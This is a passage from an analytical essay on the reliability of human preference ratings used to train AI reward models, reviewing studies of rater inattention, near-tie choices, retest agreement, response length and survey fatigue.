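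Response times can also mislead, since a long time on a query doesn't prove that anyone was reading. Barge and Gehlbach (2012), in *Using the Theory of Satisficing to Evaluate the Quality of Survey Data*, calculated how many seconds each student in two online surveys spent per question. They used the most common pace as their benchmark because students who left the survey and came back days later had distorted the averages. In the larger survey, of 20,952 students in Lithuania, 61% rushed, skipped questions, quit early or gave the same answer all the way down a list. The threshold was low, since one skipped question was enough, and skipping was the most common of the four behaviors.

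### Estimating the share of random answers

The most direct way to estimate λ is to mix in pairs with a known right answer. If the pairs are easy enough that every attentive rater gets them right, the only mistakes come from the half of the random answers that land on the wrong response:

λ = 2 × (1 − share of correct answers)

If raters answer 94% of the check questions correctly, the lapse rate is 12%, because random guesses are right half the time. The developer has to shuffle the positions of the responses so that raters who always click left also score 50%. Shuffling positions in the real queries keeps any model from benefiting from being on the left, but the left-clicks then become random votes, which still pull every result towards 50%. Asking raters to rank four responses is a more sensitive check, since a random ranking is right only 1 time in 24.

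This method assumes that raters lapse as often on the test pairs as on the real queries. A short, obvious test pair would underestimate the lapse rate for four-page memos, and a hard one would overestimate it because honest mistakes would count as lapses. Developers also cannot rely on careless raters to stand out. Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko (2009) point out that some participants skim the instructions or answer haphazardly in ways that a search for outliers won't catch, and they built trap questions to detect them. According to Roberts and colleagues, such questions may also make people more attentive afterwards. This improves the data, but the measured lapse rate may then be lower than it would be in a job without traps.

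Repeated queries are easier to set up but harder to interpret. Suppose a rater tosses a coin on 20% of queries and otherwise always picks the same response. This rater will agree with their own earlier answers 82% of the time. A rater who never lapses, but who picks their favourite only 90% of the time on the pairs they are shown, will have the same agreement rate. Only easier pairs would distinguish the two raters, because the second rater's agreement would rise towards 100% while the first's would stay at 82%.

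*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, by Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, recommends repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In its example, 500 repeats at $0.50 each add $250 to a budget of $5,000. The authors consider 15 to 20 repeats per rater enough to estimate their reliability. With 20 repeats, however, an agreement rate of 82% has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, which is too wide for deciding whom to dismiss.

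### Answers without an opinion

All of these methods assume that a careful rater has a preference to report, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this is often untrue. They draw on Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many seemed to have answered without having an opinion. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes.

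Opinions that people form on the spot are different, since they draw on views people do have. Zaller and Feldman (1992) argue that most people answer survey questions from whatever ideas are "at the top of their heads" at that moment. Someone who has just read about a plane crash may therefore answer a question about air safety differently than they would have a week earlier. Ghafouri and colleagues call such opinions constructed preferences, and distinguish them from measurement artifacts, such as answers from people who misread the task, and from genuine preferences, which should survive a change of wording or a few weeks' delay.

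They looked for all four in two public datasets. Both contain scores from 0 to 100, so the evidence comes from ratings rather than choices between two responses.

The first was PRISM, where they searched for people who had scored nearly identical exchanges more than once. They counted a gap of at least 15 points as inconsistent, which applied to 136 of 683 pairs, or 20%. A robustness check with the same similarity threshold, apparently on a much wider pool, found 55%. In 44 of the 136 pairs, the prompt, the response and the model were exactly the same, and the researchers sorted these by hand:

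- They classed 25 as non-attitudes. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
- They classed 14 as constructed preferences. One person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem either balanced or evasive.
- Four were measurement artifacts, such as a score of 47 for a reply that merely repeated the question.
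- One was a genuine but unsettled preference.

The 25 non-attitudes make up 57% of the 44 cases, but all 44 were already contradictory, so this figure does not estimate how common non-attitudes are. The sorting is also partly circular. The researchers called an answer a non-attitude when they could not imagine anyone having a stable preference about the exchange, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases of greetings and similar small talk ended up in that category. And a person comparing two greetings can prefer one without deciding whether an ordinary "hi there" deserves 50 or 100.

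The second dataset came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people recruited online each scored the same 150 prompts for harmfulness. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts and judged three of the pairs equivalent. On those three, the two scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise its power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

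These two requests do seem about equally dangerous. Another "equivalent" pair consists of a question about which degrees are common among Goldman Sachs executives and one about where its chief executive went to college. These are different questions, although both are harmless. A single researcher made these judgements.

The paper's headline figure for PluriHarms is 240 inconsistent pairs of scores out of 673, or 36%. That count includes scores for the four pairs of prompts that were not equivalent, which careful raters should score differently. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, about 106 of the 240 inconsistent pairs differed in the direction the researchers expected.

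### The 18.6% figure

The paper's best-known result is that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency differently for this result. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or child harm, and divided the variation in each person's scores within a theme by the variation in random sets of that person's scores.

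This ratio does not measure whether people would score the same prompt the same way twice. Someone who gives every prompt about privacy a 90 will look very consistent, while someone who gives 20 to a mild prompt and 90 to a serious one will look inconsistent, even if they would give the same scores again next week.

The more "consistent" half of the raters gave harm scores that were 13 points higher on average than the other half's. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgements. The gap could also arise because stricter people condemn whole themes while more permissive people distinguish between cases. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half of the 13 points.

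To count the flipped labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority view on whether its score was above 50. Compared with draws from all raters, drawing only from the consistent half changed the label for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it for 11 (7.3%). The reported 18.6% seems to be the sum of these two figures. If so, removing inconsistent raters flips only about one label in nine.

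Even 11% would be too high a figure for an ordinary dataset, because Li and colleagues chose borderline prompts, aiming for 64% of them to come from the middle three of eleven harm levels. When opinion is almost evenly split, a small change in who answers can flip the majority. But a rule that selects for uncertain predictions may produce a similar set of prompts, so the figure is more relevant to active selection than to preference data in general.

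It is also unclear whether the flipped labels are better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Li and colleagues treat disagreement over these prompts as information about people's values, and removing the more permissive half of the raters would discard some of that information.

### Variable answers as weak preferences

A person who changes their mind may still have a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, which a developer can measure and may reasonably train on. In the response model, 75% corresponds to μd = 1.1. The Bradley–Terry formula was designed for this kind of variation.

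They object that such models lump weak preferences together with answers that reflect no preference and answers that follow irrelevant features such as wording or order. Random answers from people who truly have no preference are a fairly minor problem, because they waste some money but teach the model nothing false.

Answers that follow irrelevant features are more serious because collecting more of them does not remove the error. Shuffling positions stops order from favouring either response. Wording is harder to correct for, since a developer would have to write several versions of the same prompt and compare the results.

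The objection also leaves out raters who would have had a clear preference if they had read carefully. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that inattention explains most of the inconsistency, because the inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and answer consistently on clear-cut items. But a rater who passes a short attention check may still skim a long response.

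## Whether near-ties make raters less reliable

Raters contradict themselves more often on near-ties than on clear choices, but this alone doesn't support the second premise, because the Bradley–Terry formula predicts it. If a rater picks the better response with probability p, two independent answers to the same query match with probability p² + (1 − p)². The table gives this retest agreement for a rater who follows the formula exactly, and for one who answers a fifth of queries at random and follows the formula on the rest.

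| Difference in quality | Chance of picking the better response | Retest agreement | Retest agreement with a 20% lapse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% | 57% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% | 69% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% | 76% |

The random answers lower agreement by ten percentage points at a difference of 2, but have no visible effect at 0.2, where the answers were already close to coin tosses. Repeating a query is therefore a poor way to catch carelessness on near-ties.

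Choice experiments offer a better way to measure consistency. Suppose researchers vary the extra fare for a train that saves an hour, and a traveller values the hour at $20. They might choose the faster train 88% of the time when it costs $10 more, and 12% of the time when it costs $30 more. If they were half as consistent, the figures would be 73% and 27%. They would still be indifferent at $20, but their probability of choosing the faster train would fall more gradually as the extra fare rose. Researchers can estimate consistency from how sharply this probability falls, and compare it between sets of queries.

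### Consistency in efficient designs

The best-known comparison is by Louviere, Islam and colleagues (2008), in *Designing Discrete Choice Experiments*. They suspected that statistically efficient designs might demand more mental effort from respondents, so they built 44 choice experiments on two product categories, varying the number of attributes and how much the options' levels differed. People answered less consistently as statistical efficiency rose, regardless of the number of attributes.

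This kind of result would support the premise, since a near-tie alone would not lower consistency. An obvious alternative explanation is that people's tastes differ. If half of travellers value an hour at $10 and half at $30, each may switch trains at a sharp threshold, but their pooled answers will shift gradually. A researcher who assumed that everyone valued an hour equally would mistake this gradual shift for inconsistency. Louviere and colleagues allowed for differences in taste, and the relationship remained statistically significant.

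However, this result is better evidence about trade-offs than about closeness. A design can be more efficient because its options are closer in overall appeal or because they differ more on individual attributes, and Louviere and colleagues varied the attribute differences. Two phones that differ in price, weight, battery life and camera are harder to compare than two that differ only in price, whether or not the buyer ends up liking them equally. Raters don't have to weigh so many differences in near-ties like the two polite refusals that differ by one adjective.

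Other researchers have tried to measure the complexity of a choice directly, and Contu reviews their work in *Essays on Choice Modeling*. DeShazo and Fermo (2002) varied the number of options and attributes. Error rose as the number of attributes went from seven to nine. Adding options did not always increase error, which was lowest with three options rather than two.

Swait and Adamowicz (2001) measured the complexity of a choice by its entropy, the measure from the section on informative queries, here applied to the chances of each option being chosen. They found a concave relationship between entropy and consistency, which means that each further step in complexity did more harm, or less good, than the one before. The finding seems relevant to the premise because entropy is highest for near-ties, but it doesn't isolate the effect of closeness, because entropy also rises with the number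 of options. For example, three options with chances of 80%, 10% and 10% have an entropy of 0.92 bits, almost as high as the 1 bit for two equally attractive options, although most people would find the choice among the three easy.

Some choice experiments let people decline to choose, and opting out is another sign that a choice is difficult. The studies in Contu's review conflict on whether similar options make choosing harder. Haaijer and colleagues (2001) suggest that people opt out when the options are too similar, and Dhar (1997) found that they did so more often after researchers added an attractive option than after they added an inferior one. Contu points out that this is hard to reconcile with Huber and Zwerina's advice to make the options similarly appealing. But Boxall and colleagues (2009) and Day and colleagues (2012) suggest that choices become harder as the options grow more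 different. Nadagouda and colleagues' selection method likewise assumes that people have trouble with very dissimilar pairs. Perhaps some people have trouble finding a difference that matters, while others are faced with too many differences to weigh.

People can also avoid making a hard trade-off. Flynn, Bilger and colleagues (2016), in *Are Efficient Designs Used in Discrete Choice Experiments Too Difficult for Some Respondents?*, asked the same people about end-of-life care using both a more efficient and a less efficient design. Most of them did not trade across attributes in the more efficient design. They might, for example, have chosen the cheaper care every time, whatever its other attributes. A third of those who did not trade in the more efficient design did so in the less efficient one, so they evidently cared about more than one attribute.

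Other experiments that found no increase in noise could have missed this symptom of difficulty, because someone who always takes the cheaper option can look very consistent, like the rater who compares two responses on kindness alone. However, two-thirds of the people who avoided trade-offs did so in both designs. Some may have found both too hard, but others may have cared about one attribute above all. Flynn and colleagues present the study as a single case and call for more experiments that test the same people on both designs.

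At least one field test found no harm. *Experimental design issues in choice-based conjoint applied to patient choice in healthcare* describes a randomised trial by Kinter and colleagues in which patients with schizophrenia answered either a D-efficient design or an orthogonal one, where the attributes vary independently. An overall test found no difference between the two sets of estimated weights. Less consistent answers shrink every weight in a choice model by the same factor, so the trial is good evidence against a large loss of consistency in that setting, though the test could have missed a smaller one.

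The choice experiments therefore partly support the premise. People become less consistent in some efficient designs, and some people fall back on a single attribute. The most likely cause is the effort of making trade-offs, which near-ties often, but not always, involve.

### The same choice a few minutes later

The largest study with repeated queries comes from political science. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) ran 13 surveys in which 9,472 respondents made 137,786 choices. The main survey reran eight published choice experiments, on subjects such as immigrants, housing developments and climate agreements. Respondents made five choices and then saw the first one again with the positions of the two options swapped. Depending on the experiment, 73% to 81% chose the same option both times. No respondent in any of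 the 13 surveys reported noticing the repeat, so memory probably did little to raise agreement.

Part of the disagreement seems to come from having to combine several considerations. In another of the surveys, the researchers asked people to choose between political candidates and to answer ordinary questions about the same issues. A week later, people repeated their choice of candidate 79.5% of the time, and their answers to the ordinary questions between 86.7% and 97.4% of the time.

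To explain the disagreement, Clayton and colleagues assume that every respondent prefers one of the two options and that some answers mistakenly give the other. Two answers match if both are right or both are wrong, so an error rate of about 15% produces agreement of about 75% (0.85² + 0.15² ≈ 0.75). In the response model from the previous section, that error rate corresponds to a lapse rate of about 30% with no other noise.

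If this error rate were the same for every pair, near-ties would be no less reliable than other queries, and the premise would be false. Clayton and colleagues searched hard for pairs with higher error rates. In one experiment, 474 people made choices that included pairs of proposed housing developments at five levels of dissimilarity, then repeated these choices a week later. Agreement stayed between roughly 61% and 67% and did not tend to rise as the developments became less alike.

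But dissimilar options can still be near-ties. One of the most dissimilar pairs looked like this:

- Building A has 12 homes on three storeys, all of them affordable for people on low incomes, and stands half a mile away.
- Building B has 96 homes on 12 storeys, none of them affordable, and stands two miles away.

A resident who wants affordable housing, but not next door, might find this choice very hard. One of the most similar pairs offered 10 or 12 homes, of which a quarter or half were affordable. A resident who cares mainly about affordability could choose between those immediately. The experiment shows that similarity between the descriptions has little effect on agreement, but it doesn't measure how close each respondent found the options.

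In another experiment, the researchers avoided choosing a measure of similarity. They made every possible pair from four headlines and three news sources, 48 pairs in all, and asked two separate samples of people which article they would choose. About 50 people judged each pair in one sample and about 100 in the other. If some pairs were reliably harder than others, they should have had low agreement in both samples. But the correlation between agreement in the two samples was only 0.23, which was not statistically significant.

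With samples of this size, a correlation of 0.23 is roughly what one would expect if true agreement had a standard deviation of about three percentage points across pairs. Large differences between pairs are therefore unlikely, though small ones are possible. Agreement varied much more with the rater's age. In the two samples, it was 66% and 63% among people aged 18 to 24, and 86% and 87% among those aged 55 and over.

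Averaging over people can hide the effect of near-ties, because a near-tie for one person is an easy choice for another. Suppose half of the respondents are indifferent between two articles and the other half have a firm favourite. The indifferent half will repeat their answer 50% of the time and the others 100% of the time, which gives 75% overall. If tastes vary widely, most pairs will divide people in roughly this way, with different people indifferent each time. Agreement on those pairs would then be close to 75%, even if every contradiction came from a near-tie.

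Two of the other experiments come closer to a proper test. In one, respondents chose between candidates with no party label who each took positions on four issues, such as taxes and health care. Some choices were between a candidate who was liberal on all four issues and one who was conservative on all four, while in others each candidate took two liberal and two conservative positions. After a week, people repeated about 80% of their choices between all-liberal and all-conservative candidates and about 69% of those between mixed ones.

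Clayton and colleagues designed this experiment to test whether incoherent candidates confuse people, and they consider the mixed candidates unrealistic. But a voter with liberal views on all four issues would also find the mixed candidates much closer in appeal. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the same drop would occur if the average difference in quality fell from about 2.1 to 1.5. So the experiment is decent evidence that people contradict themselves more on close choices, but not that they take less care over them.

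The other experiment gave 431 people choices between candidates, with party by far the most important attribute. People contradicted themselves more often when both candidates came from the same party. This happened mainly when they saw the same choice again within a session, and the effect almost vanished when they answered again in a later session. But only 97 people were in the later comparison, so a real effect could easily have gone undetected. The size of the within-session effect is also uncertain, because the paper's appendices give the overall agreement within a session as 88% in one place and 62% in another.

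Inattention explains some of the disagreement. In one survey, respondents who passed an attention check repeated their choices 81% of the time after a week, compared with 69% for those who failed. In another, people who said they never give joking or insincere answers to surveys repeated 79% of their choices, compared with 67% for everyone else. Even the more careful groups usually repeated only about 80% of their choices, so the kind of carelessness these checks catch cannot be the main cause. But the figures pool all pairs, so they can't show whether inattentive people are especially inconsistent on near-ties.

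These contradictions may not be errors. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a person's liking for each option fluctuates, and each answer honestly reflects the liking of the moment. Clayton and colleagues reject such accounts for most surveys of this kind, partly because experiments show that people's choices break the rules of expected utility. They acknowledge that such an account may be right in some contexts, and that their correction for errors should not be used there. If the contradictions are errors, a developer might remove some of them with better instructions or higher pay, but honest fluctuations near the point of indifference don't need fixing.

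### Responses from language models

The evidence from preference queries about AI responses is thinner. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT. One answer drew on stored personal details about the participant and the other did not. Participants could rate either answer much better or slightly better, or rate the two about the same. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

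The ten raters preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 repeat judgements. They did so in 34 of 46 cases (74%) when they had first called that answer much better, and in 17 of 29 (59%) when they had called it only slightly better. The difference is in the expected direction, but the gap of 15 percentage points has a margin of error of about 22 points, and even that treats the judgements as independent when they came from only ten people.

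The scoring also put close pairs at a disadvantage. The researchers counted a participant's move from "slightly better" to "about the same" as a failure to prefer the same answer, though such a small step would be reasonable for someone close to indifference. But they counted a move from "much better" to "slightly better" as agreement.

The figure for strong preferences is perhaps more surprising than the gap. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, 74% agreement implies that people pick their favourite only about 85% of the time, even when they had called it much better. If that held up in a larger sample, much of the unreliability in preference data would be unrelated to near-ties and would affect random selection too.

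The study also illustrates that the difference between two texts is only loosely related to the difference in their quality. For each participant, the researchers started with 100 pairs and used a language model to pick the 15 with the most substantial differences based on personal details. Even so, participants judged 148 of the 821 pairs in the cleaned dataset to be about the same.

Because agreement on slight preferences was so low, the researchers trained and tested their reward model only on clear ones. That left 291 of the 673 judgements in which a participant had preferred one answer. A selection rule that filled the study with near-ties would have left even more of the paid work unused.

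Nvidia's HelpSteer3, a much larger dataset, allows a comparison between raters, though not between one rater's answers on different days. It records which response each rater preferred and how strongly, on a scale from 1 to 3. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) compared each rater's preference with the other raters' whenever the others all preferred the same response. When the others' preferences were weak, with an average strength of 1.5 or less, the rater agreed with them 96.35% of the time. When their preferences were stronger, the rater agreed in all 3,929 cases.

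These figures look almost too good, partly because a judgement is checked only when the other raters agree. If three raters split two to one, only the dissenter's judgement qualifies, because the other two raters would each be compared with two people who disagree. If all three agree, all three judgements qualify, so each unanimous pair counts three times and each split pair only once. The published counts fit exactly three judgements per pair, with 118 split pairs out of 2,467.

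A split rate of 5% is still very low for a matter of opinion. Nvidia may have removed outlying judgements before it released the data, which would leave the pairs that divided people most under-represented. The audit shows that strong preferences are more reproducible than weak ones. But as Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge, it can't distinguish a larger difference in quality from a lower level of noise, and the premise depends on that distinction.

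On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare responses from two models and can declare a tie. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, looked at pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes between them. The median pair had a tie rate of 11.4%. Among closely matched models, where neither won more than 60% of the decisive votes, the median was 21.1%. This second median is based on only six of the 34 pairs in Lee's main analysis, but across all the pairs, tie rates tended to be higher where winning margins were smaller (a correlation of −0.575).

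Ties became more common as the models became more evenly matched, which suggests that many visitors read enough to notice when two responses were about equally good. Declaring a tie could also be a shortcut, like answering "don't know" in a survey, but if visitors had clicked it mainly to save effort, there would be little reason for ties to follow how evenly the models were matched. If the site had forced the visitors who noticed a near-tie to choose, their answers would have looked like random noise because they had no preference, not because they were saving effort.

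Even among closely matched models, visitors picked a winner about four times out of five. These preferences may have been real, because a model that writes better code and worse poetry than its rival might win half of all votes even if no two responses were nearly tied. An algorithm that selects pairs of models with similar ratings could therefore send raters many comparisons with an obvious winner. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos's method would select such pairs if the items it ranked were models.

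### Indifference, less effort or wasted effort

Low agreement on near-ties has at least three possible explanations. Raters may have read both responses and found them equally good, given up early because the choice looked hard, or tried harder than usual and still ended up guessing.

Response times offer some evidence that raters don't normally give up on near-ties. People often spend longer on near-ties than on clear choices, as Oud and colleagues (2016) found, even though a wrong answer matters little when the options are almost equally good. When raters respond this way, near-ties take up their time more than they lower the quality of their answers. If a near-tie takes 60 seconds and a clear choice takes 30, a developer who pays by the hour pays as much for one near-tie as for two clear choices. A rater who is paid per query instead earns less per hour on near-ties, and so has a reason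 to stop trying.

Average response times can hide raters who guess quickly on near-ties. Suppose that on near-ties, 70% of raters deliberate for 60 seconds and 30% click at random after five. The average is about 44 seconds, still well above the 30 seconds for a clear choice, even though the random clicks carry no information about preferences. To find these raters, a researcher has to look at the whole distribution of times, especially whether very fast answers become more common as the options get closer.

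People's reports of their own certainty fit honest indifference best. Contu, Olsen and colleagues (2011) suggest that people feel surer of a choice when the options differ more in value to them. Someone who had barely looked at the options would have little basis for such a judgement. But this applies to people who have at least compared the options, so it is less reassuring about a rater who faces two four-page memos and decides after one paragraph that they are much the same.

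The retest figures, the HelpSteer3 audit and the Arena tie rates describe only raters' answers, and all of them fit more than one explanation. To separate the explanations, a researcher would need to measure, on the same query, how close the two responses are in quality and how much effort the rater makes. The measure of closeness has to be independent of the answer being tested. For instance, raters could score each response separately a few weeks earlier, and the researcher could then pair responses with similar or different scores. Timing each answer would give a rough measure of effort.

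A randomly assigned bonus for accuracy would help further. It should make no difference to raters who have read both responses and find them equally good. Raters who had been giving up early should take longer and notice differences they had missed, so their choices would follow the earlier scores more closely. Raters who were already trying hard might take even longer, but their answers would not improve.

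## Long comparisons and long sessions

Length could harm preference data in two ways. People may answer a long comparison less carefully than a short one, which is part of the second premise. A long session may also tire them, so that later answers get worse even when the queries are short and easy, which is part of the fourth premise. The two problems need different remedies, since giving people breaks doesn't shorten the comparisons.

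### More rows in a table

Researchers can lengthen a query in a choice experiment by adding attributes, but this also changes what people infer from the attributes already there. If a table doesn't give a Senate candidate's position on health care, voters guess it from the candidate's party. Once the table includes the position, party matters less, even to voters who read every word. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2019) call this masking in *Beyond the breaking point?*, and they designed preregistered experiments to distinguish it from satisficing.

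The researchers first told 2,489 people a candidate's party, age and positions on same-sex marriage and health care, and asked them to guess other facts, such as the name of the candidate's elementary school. A fact could serve as filler if none of the four core attributes shifted the guesses by more than seven percentage points. In the second stage, people chose one candidate from each of 15 pairs. Each pair appeared in a table with the four core attributes and a randomly assigned number of fillers, eventually up to 35. Only five fillers had passed the guessing test. The researchers picked the rest using their own judgement after the first wave of results had shown little effect.

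With no fillers, belonging to the respondent's party raised a candidate's chance of being chosen by 19.8 percentage points. Adding fillers never reduced this effect below 14.7 points. In a second sample of 2,786 people who took surveys less often, it fell from 19.7 points to a low of 14.6, and the effect of agreeing on same-sex marriage fell from 19.0 to 12.2. If random answers were the only cause, these drops would mean that 26% to 36% of answers had become random.

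Some fillers, such as the name of a school, are easy to ignore. In another experiment, 3,307 people chose between hotel rooms, and the fillers were things a guest might care about, such as the material of the pillows. Having an ocean view instead of a mountain view raised a room's chances of being chosen by 17.5 points with no fillers, 14.1 with six and 8.2 with 18. The other effects shrank in roughly the same proportion. More random answers would produce that pattern. If most people had instead relied on the same single attribute, its effect would have stayed large while the others shrank sharply.

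However, the ocean view would affect even a careful guest's choices less when other features matter too. Suppose a guest picks the ocean view 70% of the time when the rooms are otherwise identical. If other features favour the ocean-view room by 2 log-odds units in half of the choices and the other room by 2 in the rest, the guest picks the ocean view 59% of the time under the Bradley–Terry formula. Bansak and colleagues found a similar decline when people rated each room separately, which counts against this explanation, though that decline may also come from people stretching a fixed rating scale over more features. The halving is best treated as an upper limit on the harm from the extra reading.

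A table with 22 attributes is also much easier to use than two long texts. A voter who cares about party can go straight to that row and compare the two entries. Unless the developer splits the texts into separate claims, a rater who cares about accuracy has to read both responses in full to be sure of finding a mistake, because it could be in any sentence.

### How much of a long text people read

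Rettig and Blom (2024), in *Investigating Respondent Attention to Experimental Text Lengths*, tested this on 4,026 members of a panel drawn at random from the German population. The survey asked how people would vote in a referendum on leaving the European Union. The text above the question included an instruction to click on the survey's logo instead of answering, which nobody would do without reading the instruction. The researchers varied the length of the text at random and put the instruction just before the final sentence.

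When the text had 58 words, 79.4% of people followed the instruction to click on the logo. The figure fell to 64.9% with one extra paragraph, 57.5% with two and 41.1% with four, which brought the text to 347 words. People who missed the instruction spent about the same time on the page regardless of the text's length, so they had probably skipped the text.

Two things limit what this means for raters. People could answer the referendum question without reading the text, while a rater needs to read at least part of each response. And missing a sentence only matters if it would have changed the rater's answer. When it would have, the damage can be considerable. Suppose 41% of raters notice that the legal memo relies on a repealed statute on its fourth page, and they choose the sound memo 88% of the time. The rest find the flawed memo slightly better written and choose the sound one only 40%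 of the time. Overall, 60% of answers favour the sound memo, and the reward model learns a reward difference of 0.4 instead of the 2 it would learn if every rater noticed.

De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded what raters read during actual preference queries. They blurred the text of 1,000 prompts with two chatbot responses each, so raters had to move the mouse over the words to reveal them. Three raters judged each pair, and each of the 300 raters judged ten pairs. A prompt and its responses averaged 356 words, close to the length of Rettig and Blom's longest text.

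Participants rarely skipped words at the start of a response but skipped more and more towards the end. They skipped about 22 words of the response they rejected and 16 of the one they chose. Such skipping is weak satisficing as Krosnick describes it, or a sensible way to save effort if the response was already clearly worse.

The skipping did not seem to affect agreement. Raters who agreed had read 58% of the words, and those who disagreed had read 57%. Short words such as "the" rarely register as read, so even a thorough reader would score well below 100%. But two raters who both stop before the mistake will agree, so agreement is a poor test of whether the skipped text mattered. Raters who disagreed read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word against 315, which fits the earlier evidence that people slow down on hard choices instead of giving up. De Langis and colleagues left out the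 longest tenth of the pairs and gave every participant about the same amount to read, so we can't tell from the study what happens with much longer texts.

### Legal documents with the length reversed

In *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), lawyers compared far longer texts. The researchers had a language model carry out 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief, and varied its instructions to get documents of "excellent", "good" and "intermediate" quality. Across 1,530 comparisons, 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience picked the document of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time.

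In 99.3% of these comparisons, the better document was also the longer one. Length may have helped the lawyers choose, though they can't have relied on it alone, or they would have been right almost every time. The researchers therefore replaced the weaker document in some pairs with a new one meant to be longer than the excellent document by as much as the old one had been shorter. If the excellent document had 2,000 words and the intermediate one 1,000, the target for the new one was 3,000. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of their earlier pairs again in this form. They picked the excellent document in 43.7% of them, down from 70.3% the first time.

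If length helps a long document exactly as much as it hurts a short one, about two-thirds of the original advantage over chance goes with length. The estimate is rough, and anything from 44% to 94% would fit the data. The same figures would arise if lawyers went by length alone in 27% of comparisons and picked the better document 60% of the time in the others:

- Before the change: 27% + 73% × 60% ≈ 70%
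- After the change: 73% × 60% ≈ 44%

The reversed pairs were also longer overall (5,000 words in the example instead of 3,000), so the lawyers may have answered more of them at random. But random answers would move the 70.3% towards 50%, not below it. The result of 43.7% therefore suggests that the lawyers were more likely to vote for a text because it was longer, although with only twelve lawyers it could still be chance.

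Favouring length may not have been a mistake. Yang and colleagues point out that a longer legal document may cover more exceptions, and that the new documents may have differed in more than length. The experiment shows that a change in length can reverse experts' choices, but not which choices were right.

The times are perhaps stronger evidence. The median comparison took 1.9 minutes, while the same pool of lawyers took 4.7 minutes to score a single document against a checklist. Each lawyer who compared documents on a task saw three documents in three pairings, so the whole set would take about six minutes at the median pace. The typical differences in length imply that the three documents totaled roughly 4,500 words, which would take about 22 minutes to read at 300 milliseconds per word. Even if these estimates are well off, many of the lawyers can't have read every word.

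Experts may not need 300 milliseconds per word. Rettig and Blom used this speed as a cut-off for suspiciously fast answers, and it wrongly flagged 10% of their respondents, who had followed the hidden instruction. Highly educated people made up 44% of this group but only 33% of the sample. The quick comparisons also matched the intended order of quality better than the slow checklists, which scored the better document higher only 54% of the time. Some of that advantage presumably came from length.

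None of this evidence directly compares accuracy on short and long texts, but one breakdown groups comparisons by the difference in length between the two documents. Lawyers picked the better document 64.0% of the time in the quarter of comparisons with the smallest difference and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest. The pairs with the largest length differences probably had the most text, but they probably also had the largest differences in quality, which should have made them easier. Fatigue or skimming could have offset that advantage, so the similar accuracy doesn't show that the extra reading was harmless.

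There is good evidence that people leave more of a long text unread, and some evidence that length itself sways their choices. The number of wrong answers this causes depends on where in the texts the decisive differences are.

### Later questions in long surveys

The classic evidence that effort also falls over a session comes from ordinary questionnaires. Herzog and Bachman (1981) compared a long questionnaire that 1,050 high-school seniors completed in 1978 with five shorter ones given to national samples of seniors. When large sets of items came late in the long questionnaire, students were more likely to give the same answer to all or most of them. The groups came from different samples, so other differences between the students could explain part of the result.

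Galesic and Bosnjak (2009), in *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*, shuffled blocks of questions in a web survey so that the same question came early for some people and late for others. When questions came later, people answered faster, wrote less in reply to open questions and varied their answers less. Practice could explain the faster answers, but it is harder to see why it would make people write less.

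The researchers also randomly varied whether people were told the survey would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes. *Surely Shorter is Better?* (Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues, 2025) reports that 75% of those told 10 minutes started it, compared with 65% for 20 minutes and 62% for 30. Raters who can choose their tasks may likewise avoid long ones, which would leave those tasks to less selective raters.

Careless answering can also build up over much longer periods. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* (2026) describes a small study in which people answered the same kinds of questions repeatedly for many months. They coped with the burden by answering quickly, and their answers became more neutral.

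But longer surveys don't always produce worse answers. Hanson and colleagues sent 4,000 Austrian households either a full survey of 274 questions, expected to take 50 minutes, or a version with 182, expected to take 35. The longer version lowered the response rate from 38% to 34%, but made no detectable difference to answer quality among those who took part. Out of the 121 questions checked in both versions, people skipped an average of 3.4 in the long one and 3.2 in the short one. Answers to 21 questions about values, placed in the final section, were just as varied in the long version.

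The households received €5 in advance and a voucher for €10 or €25 at the end, so they may have been unusually willing. The comparison also would not detect any loss of effort in the first half-hour, which both groups had to complete.

### Thirty choices in a row

Raters do much the same task over and over, unlike people answering a survey with varied questions. In a companion study from 2018, Bansak and colleagues tested repetition directly by asking people to make 30 choices between presidential candidates. The main sample was 4,921 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and another 1,613 came from a commercial survey panel. Each person saw between 4 and 20 attributes per candidate, always including party and education.

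The researchers measured how much of the variation in choices these two attributes explained. That share would have fallen towards zero if people had started to choose at random.

| Choice | Variation explained | Effect of party | Effect of education |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.104 | 26.3 points | 18.6 points |
| Second | 0.079 | 23.8 points | 15.2 points |
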